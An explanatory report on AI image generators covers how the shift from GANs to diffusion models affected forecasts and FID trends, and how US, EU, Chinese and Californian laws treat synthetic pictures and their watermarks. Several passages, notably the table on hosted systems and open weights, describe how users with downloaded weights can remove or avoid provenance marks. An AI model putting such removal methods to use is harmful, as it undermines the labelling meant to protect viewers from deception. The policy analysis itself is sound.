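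The opposing view is that the change mattered because text prompts removed the need for skill and for training on each target. The timing supports this. StyleGAN2 was making convincing faces from 2020, but Dufour and colleagues found that AI pictures stayed rare in fact checks for three more years, becoming common only after DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and similar products appeared in 2022. A random face from StyleGAN2 could serve as a profile picture, as one did in the Hunter Biden case, but it could not show a politician being arrested.

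That evidence is not conclusive, because publicity about AI grew at the same time and fact-checkers may have begun to look harder for synthetic pictures. Token models and some GANs also accept text prompts, as diffusion models do. The decisive change was probably training on captioned pictures of almost every subject. The technique therefore mattered little for forecasting realism but a great deal for forecasting who would use it and for what. It also mattered for detection, since detectors trained on GAN pictures missed most diffusion pictures.

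A 2021 forecast that GANs were finished would also have been wrong about technique. *ROAD* (2026) turns large text-to-image models into one-step generators in a single stage of training. It uses only an adversarial loss, while most competing methods combine several losses. With SDXL as the teacher, its FID of 11.03 was the best in the comparison. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its FID was much better than that of competing four-step methods, but its scores for predicted human preference were slightly lower.

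On ImageNet, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) also relies on adversarial training, after a first phase in which the generator learns to imitate a teacher. Both methods build on models already trained in other ways. Adversarial training has come back mainly as a finishing stage. Neither the people who expected GANs to dominate nor those who dismissed them had predicted this.

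### Extrapolating the FID

The FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels seems to offer a more objective basis for forecasts. It fell from 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, first described in 2018, to 3.94 for the best diffusion system of 2021. If it had kept falling by the same proportion each year, about 17%, its value in year $t$ would be

$$F(t)=6.95\times\left(\frac{3.94}{6.95}\right)^{(t-2018)/3}.$$

| Year | Trend | Achieved | System |
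|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.95 | 6.95 | BigGAN-deep |
| 2021 | 3.94 | 3.94 | two diffusion models in sequence |
| 2024 | 2.23 | 1.55 | MAR-H |
| 2026 | 1.53 | 1.29 | W-Flow, one step |
| 2026 | 1.53 | 0.72 | pMF-H, trained on FID itself |
| 2030 | 0.72 | – | – |

The trend came close to the 1.29 that Han and colleagues reported in 2026, even though the leading technique had changed more than once. Some of this is luck, because many curves fit two points, and a straight line through the same two would have reached zero before the end of 2024.

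The larger problem is that once FID falls below 1.68, the score of real photographs kept out of training, a lower score no longer shows that pictures look more real. The trend reaches 1.68 in mid-2025, and MAR-H scored below that in 2024. The trend does not reach 0.72 until 2030, but Yang and colleagues reached that score four years early by making FID the training target.

Nine generators from three families, trained the same way, all finished with an FID between 0.72 and 0.79. Their six-network ratios, on which real photographs score 1, ranged from 4.86 to 22.48. Three models had the same FID of 0.72 but ratios of 4.86, 6.01 and 10.18. The training turned the smallest JiT model, which normally takes many steps, into a one-step generator. Its FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76, which a forecaster who followed only FID would have recorded as a large improvement, but its ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48.

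Image generators still have room to improve on broader scores. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses a different distance and averages the ratio over 14 feature networks. DiT averages 3.98 and the strongest generator about 2.05, compared with 1 for real photographs. DiT's ratio ranges from 0.99 to 8.92 across individual networks, so a forecast based on just one could make the remaining gap look very small or very large. These scores would also lose their value if developers trained on them.

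### What a better indicator would track

Hwang's errors suggest measuring what an ordinary person can make, and at what cost. An open question on the prediction market Manifold, *Instant deepfakes of anyone (doing anything) by the end of 2027?*, comes close to this. For a yes, an outsider must be able to get almost any photograph from a description and up to 50 sample pictures of the people in it. The method must work for up to five people at once, take no more than an hour and cost no more than $100. At least one of ten attempts must look believable on casual inspection. In 2026, traders put the chance at 81%.

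The question has two weaknesses as an indicator. It depends on access as well as technical ability, and several traders thought that companies' content filters were the only remaining obstacle. The $100 limit also hardly matters any more, because $100 buys more than 470 pictures even from the top-rated system, at 21 cents each.

The cost of one usable picture would be more informative. If an attempt costs $c$, checking it costs $h$ in the user's time, and a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the average cost is

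$$\frac{c+h}{p}.$$

Suppose one system charges 4 cents per picture and succeeds a quarter of the time, while another charges 21 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. Each usable picture then costs 16 cents from the first system and 23 cents from the second, excluding the user's time. If checking each picture takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $18 an hour, those costs rise to 76 and 40 cents, and the more expensive system is the better value. For a fair measure, testers would need to use new prompts each time and count every attempt, not just the best ones.

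The computation needed to train a generator matters too, because it affects who can build one without a company's filters. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports an FID of 1.19 with about a tenth of the training computation of earlier one-step methods with similar scores. A chart of FID would show a barely visible improvement on 1.29 and omit the reduction in computation. In 2020 Hwang had already asked researchers to agree on common standards for reporting progress, because their uneven documentation made forecasting difficult.

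None of these measures tracks harm. Counts of AI pictures in fact checks come closer, but a harmless hoax adds as much to the count as a damaging fake. Forecasters would therefore also need to record how many people saw each picture and what they did as a result.

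## Laws and safeguards: what depends on the kind of generator

Few laws on synthetic pictures depend on how a generator makes them. The one American statute with GANs in its title also covers other techniques. Later laws in the United States, the European Union and China apply to certain kinds of picture, or to the people who make and spread them, so the move from GANs to diffusion models opened no obvious gap in these laws. The technique matters more when companies try to comply, because it affects where they can put a watermark and how easily a user can remove it. It matters even more whether the developer runs the generator on its own servers or publishes the weights.

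### A statute about GANs

The U.S. *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, or IOGAN Act, became law on 23 December 2020, a few months after Ho and colleagues published their diffusion model. Congress defined a GAN as a machine learning process in which a generator and a discriminator "compete against each other to become more accurate".

BigGAN and StyleGAN fit this definition, and so does Diffusion2GAN, although it was distilled from a diffusion model. Ho and colleagues' diffusion model and a plain next-token Transformer do not. Stable Diffusion would be a difficult case, because its decoder was trained against a discriminator but its denoising network was not.

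None of the duties in the law depends on its definition of a GAN. The National Science Foundation must support research on "manipulated or synthesized content", with GAN output as one example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must support research on measurements and standards for GANs "or other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content". Congress used the same broad wording when it asked the two agencies to report within a year on working with companies to detect such content. Congress also found that GANs were unlikely to remain the only way to make credible deepfakes.

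The move from GANs to diffusion models thus made only the IOGAN Act's title out of date. Little was at stake, because the statute applies mainly to government and not to companies, as AGORA's database of AI laws notes in its entry *IOGAN Act*. Still, if Congress had paid only for research on GAN output, the agencies might have funded detectors that missed most diffusion pictures.

### Laws on pictures and conduct

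The later laws name an output or an actor. The table gives their main terms.

| Law | What it covers | Who must act | Applies from | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | intimate pictures published without consent, real or synthetic | people who publish them; platforms | 19 May 2025 for crimes, 19 May 2026 for platforms | up to 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms |
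| China's labelling measures | AI-generated text, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes | providers, platforms, users | 1 September 2025 | set by other Chinese laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI-generated pictures, video and sound | providers with over 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-generated content, including deepfakes | providers and professional users | 2 August 2026 | up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
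| EU ban on nudification systems | systems that make intimate pictures without consent, or child sexual abuse material | providers and professional users | 2 December 2026 | up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

DeepNude, an app that "undressed" people in photographs and caused an outcry in 2019, used a GAN. Later tools do the same thing by using diffusion models to repaint part of a photograph. The harm to the person in the picture is the same, but a law limited to GANs would not have covered the later tools.

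The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this problem by defining a "digital forgery" as an intimate picture of an identifiable person made with software, machine learning, artificial intelligence or any other technological means. A platform must remove a reported picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, and federal prosecutors enforce the Act's criminal provisions.

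The picture must also be indistinguishable from an authentic one to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. People still recognise many synthetic pictures. On a strict reading, a fake that most viewers could identify might fall outside the definition, even if it humiliated the victim just as much.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets a lower threshold for realism. Its ban covers "realistic" material, which according to the recitals means that the face, voice or body has to look or sound credible. The ban applies even if the setting is absurd, but it doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

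For companies that supply a system, the ban applies in two situations. One is that making such material is the system's intended purpose. The other has three parts:

- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible;
- a user can get it without significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

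Architecture matters in this test only as evidence of what a system can do, so the same test would apply to a GAN. Two companies selling the same diffusion Transformer could face different outcomes if one had removed nude pictures from the training data and filtered prompts while the other had done neither.

The second situation also involves general-purpose tools. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had urged the EU to hold providers and deployers responsible, and pointed out that people can misuse ordinary face-swapping apps as well as services that advertise nudification. The AI Act defines deployers as people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. Someone who makes such a picture for private use is therefore probably not a deployer, though criminal law may still apply.

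Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* dates the first formal step, the Council's negotiating position, to 13 March 2026. The ban took effect less than nine months later. Companies and regulators have not yet established how much change counts as "significant technical modification". This uncertainty matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

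### Laws on labelling

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic pictures, video, sound and text in a form that software can read. Deployers must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A synthetic picture of a dragon therefore needs the machine-readable mark but no visible label.

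The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a provider and who counts as a deployer. A company that retrains someone else's generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. An advertising agency that uses a generator to put a celebrity in an advertisement is a deployer, but a client that only commissioned it is not. Platforms that only pass on other people's pictures are neither, so the Commission can only encourage them to preserve the marks. Providers do not have to mark the output of systems that assist with standard editing or leave the input substantially unchanged.

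California law defines generative AI as a system whose synthetic content emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. This definition covers GANs, diffusion models and token Transformers. Large providers must put a hidden disclosure in each image that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed these requirements from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027.

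China adopted a general definition earlier. Rules in force since January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", meaning the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make content. The 2025 labelling measures refer simply to AI-generated content. They require visible labels in many uses and hidden labels in the file's metadata, and they encourage watermarks.

Chinese platforms have to check what users upload and sort it into three groups. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform tells viewers that the content is synthetic. If the uploader declares it as AI-made but the metadata has no label, the platform describes it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected synthetic. The kind of generator matters in this third case, because a detector trained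 only on the traces of older generators will miss pictures from new ones.

### What the European code requires

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible. These requirements give engineers little detail, but *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns them into specific measures. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 apply either way.

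Because no single method meets all four requirements, signatories must use two methods for pictures. The first is digitally signed metadata, which identifies the picture as synthetic and reveals tampering. The second is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which can remain after someone strips the metadata. Signatories must also provide a free way to check for both, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. A provider that replaces its checker must ensure that the new one still detects old marks.

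Bontcheva and colleagues treat forensic detectors, which look for traces left unintentionally, as optional because they judged the detectors too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on pictures circulating online, which supports that decision.

The Code describes signed metadata in neutral terms, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, observes that only C2PA meets the description. C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from and how people have edited it. A company may in principle choose something else, but for now it has no practical alternative.

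### Hosted systems and open weights

A company that runs its generator on its own servers can add any of these marks before the user receives the picture, but someone who downloads the weights controls the whole process and can leave most of them out.

| Where the mark goes | Generators it suits | How a user with the weights can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | all | save the picture without it |
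| Finished picture | all | skip the marking program |
| Starting noise | diffusion models with a reversible sampler | start from ordinary noise |
| Choice of tokens | token Transformers | sample without the added preference |
| Weights of the decoder or generator | latent diffusion models, token models, GANs | replace or retrain that part |

A watermark added after an image is generated can be easy to disable. Stable Diffusion's public code marked each finished picture this way, and Fernandez and colleagues noted that a user could turn the watermark off by removing a single line of code. Their own method, which puts the mark in the decoder's weights, is harder to defeat.

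When a model's weights are open, its architecture affects how long a watermark built into them lasts. A latent diffusion model's decoder is a separate network, so a user can replace it with an unmarked decoder that reads the same latents. Token models also have a separate decoder that can be replaced. A GAN that works directly on pixels has no such part, so removing the mark would probably require further training or an attack on the finished pictures. With any of these designs, someone willing to retrain the network can eventually remove the mark.

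The first draft of the European code suggested that developers of open-weight models put marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage model developers to build in watermarking. Providers of open-source systems can simply advise users in their documentation not to remove metadata marks, while other providers must prohibit removal in their terms.

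The Code also relaxes the rule on signing keys for software that runs on a user's own computer. A signature can be trusted only if its key stays secret, and a determined user can extract the key from a program on their own machine. Signed metadata from a user's computer is therefore weaker evidence than the same metadata from a company's server.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Article 50 applies to AI systems, which people can use directly, not to the models inside them. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the final guidelines distinguish open-source systems, which remain subject to Article 50, from open-source components such as models. A company that builds an app around downloaded weights must mark the app's pictures. A developer who publishes only the weights may have no such duty, and a hobbyist who runs them for private use is not a deployer.

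From 2027, California plans to bar websites that offer the code or weights of generative systems from knowingly providing any system that lacks the required disclosures. This could keep unmarked systems off the major sites, but it cannot stop users from removing the marking step after they download a system.

### Compute thresholds

Another part of the AI Act depends on how much computation was used to train a model. Developers of "general-purpose" models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train and can generate language, or pictures or video from text. A model that accepts only ImageNet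 labels as input would not meet the second condition, however much computation it used.

The test does not mention GANs or diffusion, but it can still treat them differently because they need different amounts of training. An A100 processor can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 TFLOP/s). If training uses 40% of that capacity, $n$ days on one processor amount to

$$C=n\times 86{,}400\times 312\times10^{12}\times 0.40\approx 1.08\times10^{19}\,n.$$

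GigaGAN took 4,783 A100-days and Diffusion2GAN took 43.6. The developers' figure of 150,000 A100-hours for Diffusion2GAN's teacher, Stable Diffusion 1.5, comes to 6,250 days.

| What is counted | A100-days | FLOP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion2GAN alone | 43.6 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |
| GigaGAN | 4,783 | 5.2 × 10²² | 52% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6,250 | 6.7 × 10²² | 67% |
| Diffusion2GAN with its teacher | 6,294 | 6.8 × 10²² | 68% |
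| Threshold | 9,274 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 100% |

All of these models fall below the threshold, but Diffusion2GAN's total grows more than a hundredfold once the teacher's training is included. It makes sense to include that training because the student could not have trained without the teacher and because, under a recital of the AI Act, a model's cumulative training computation includes synthetic data generation.

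The results are sensitive to the assumption that training used 40% of the processors' capacity. GigaGAN would cross the threshold only at about 78%, which is unrealistic. Diffusion2GAN and its teacher combined would cross it at about 59%, which is high but less unrealistic. Slower 32-bit arithmetic would lower every total.

The Commission has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Diffusion2GAN's training used 0.7% of the computation used to train its original diffusion model. A company could therefore distil a large diffusion model into a fast one-step generator without taking on a provider's duties for the result, though the original developer would keep its own duties.

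Compute thresholds also become less effective as training needs less compute, because a future image model could be better than today's and still fall below $10^{23}$ FLOP. This has little effect on labelling, because Article 50 has no compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a higher threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is about 200 times GigaGAN's total training compute.

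### Whether companies mark their pictures

Before the European duty began, most widely used image generators did not mark their images adequately. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, in *Missing the Mark* (2025), examined 50 of them and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labelling in 18%. These figures are a baseline and do not measure how well the law works.

Marks also have to reach the viewer. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made pictures and videos on major platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. So a generator can comply fully while most people who see its pictures never learn that they are synthetic. The EU decided not to treat platforms as deployers, which leaves their labelling largely to voluntary effort and other laws.

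Some platforms have tried to help people identify AI-generated pictures. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, dates Meta's approach to labelling to February 2024 and describes a newer research demo that helps people check whether Meta AI made a picture. Reinisch is Meta's head of public policy in Europe, and the announcement describes the company's policy without measuring how many pictures get a label.

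The list of signatories to the European code is the best recent evidence of intentions. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 organisations at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX models. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI were not on the list, nor was Alibaba, which makes the open-weight model with the highest rating in the public votes.

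The count of 103 signatories is a poor guide to how many pictures carry marks. Signatories to that section include Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, neither of which is known for image generators. A single large company may produce more pictures than all the small ones together. A company can also comply with Article 50 without signing.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August as the start of enforcement, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks. Most of the generators in use in the autumn of 2026 were therefore still in their grace period. Repeating the 50-system survey in 2027 would be the first fair test of the law.

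### Neutral laws and specific codes

The main argument for leaving the technique out of a law is that techniques change quickly. Congress accepted this in 2020 when it predicted rivals to GANs. The European Commission refers to the AI Act's "technology neutral approach", though in a passage about police use. Neutral wording also stops developers from escaping a rule by changing the training objective. A law that listed kinds of generator would invite arguments about how to classify hybrids such as BitDance.

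The law professor Paul Ohm argued the opposite in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He saw an advantage in tying a law to a particular technology, because when that technology fades, lawmakers must look at the problem again instead of letting old rules cover things they never considered. Ohm was writing about surveillance, but his argument has some force here because Article 50 treats a picture from a company's server the same as one made with downloaded weights, although the safeguards available for each are very different.

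Vague standards also cause problems. A developer who has to make a mark "robust" needs to know which edits it must withstand, and the answer differs between a mark in the starting noise and one in the decoder. The first draft of the European code was stricter than the final version for the models whose marks are easiest to remove. That draft's suggestion about weights was technically specific, but it concerned open release and would have applied to both GANs and diffusion models.

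Technology-neutral wording has worked better for laws that prohibit harmful pictures. A victim of a fake intimate picture gains nothing from a law whose application depends on whether a discriminator was involved, and the change from GANs to diffusion has already tested such wording. Marking is different, because a rule that doesn't take into account where the mark is placed can require one that a user can delete in a second. The EU compromises by keeping the statute general and putting the technical details in a code, which will be reviewed at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

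This answers much of Ohm's concern if the reviews happen and regulators have something to measure. They currently have little to measure. Bontcheva and colleagues let a signatory replace the two layers with one new technique if the signatory can prove that it performs equally well on recognised benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review.
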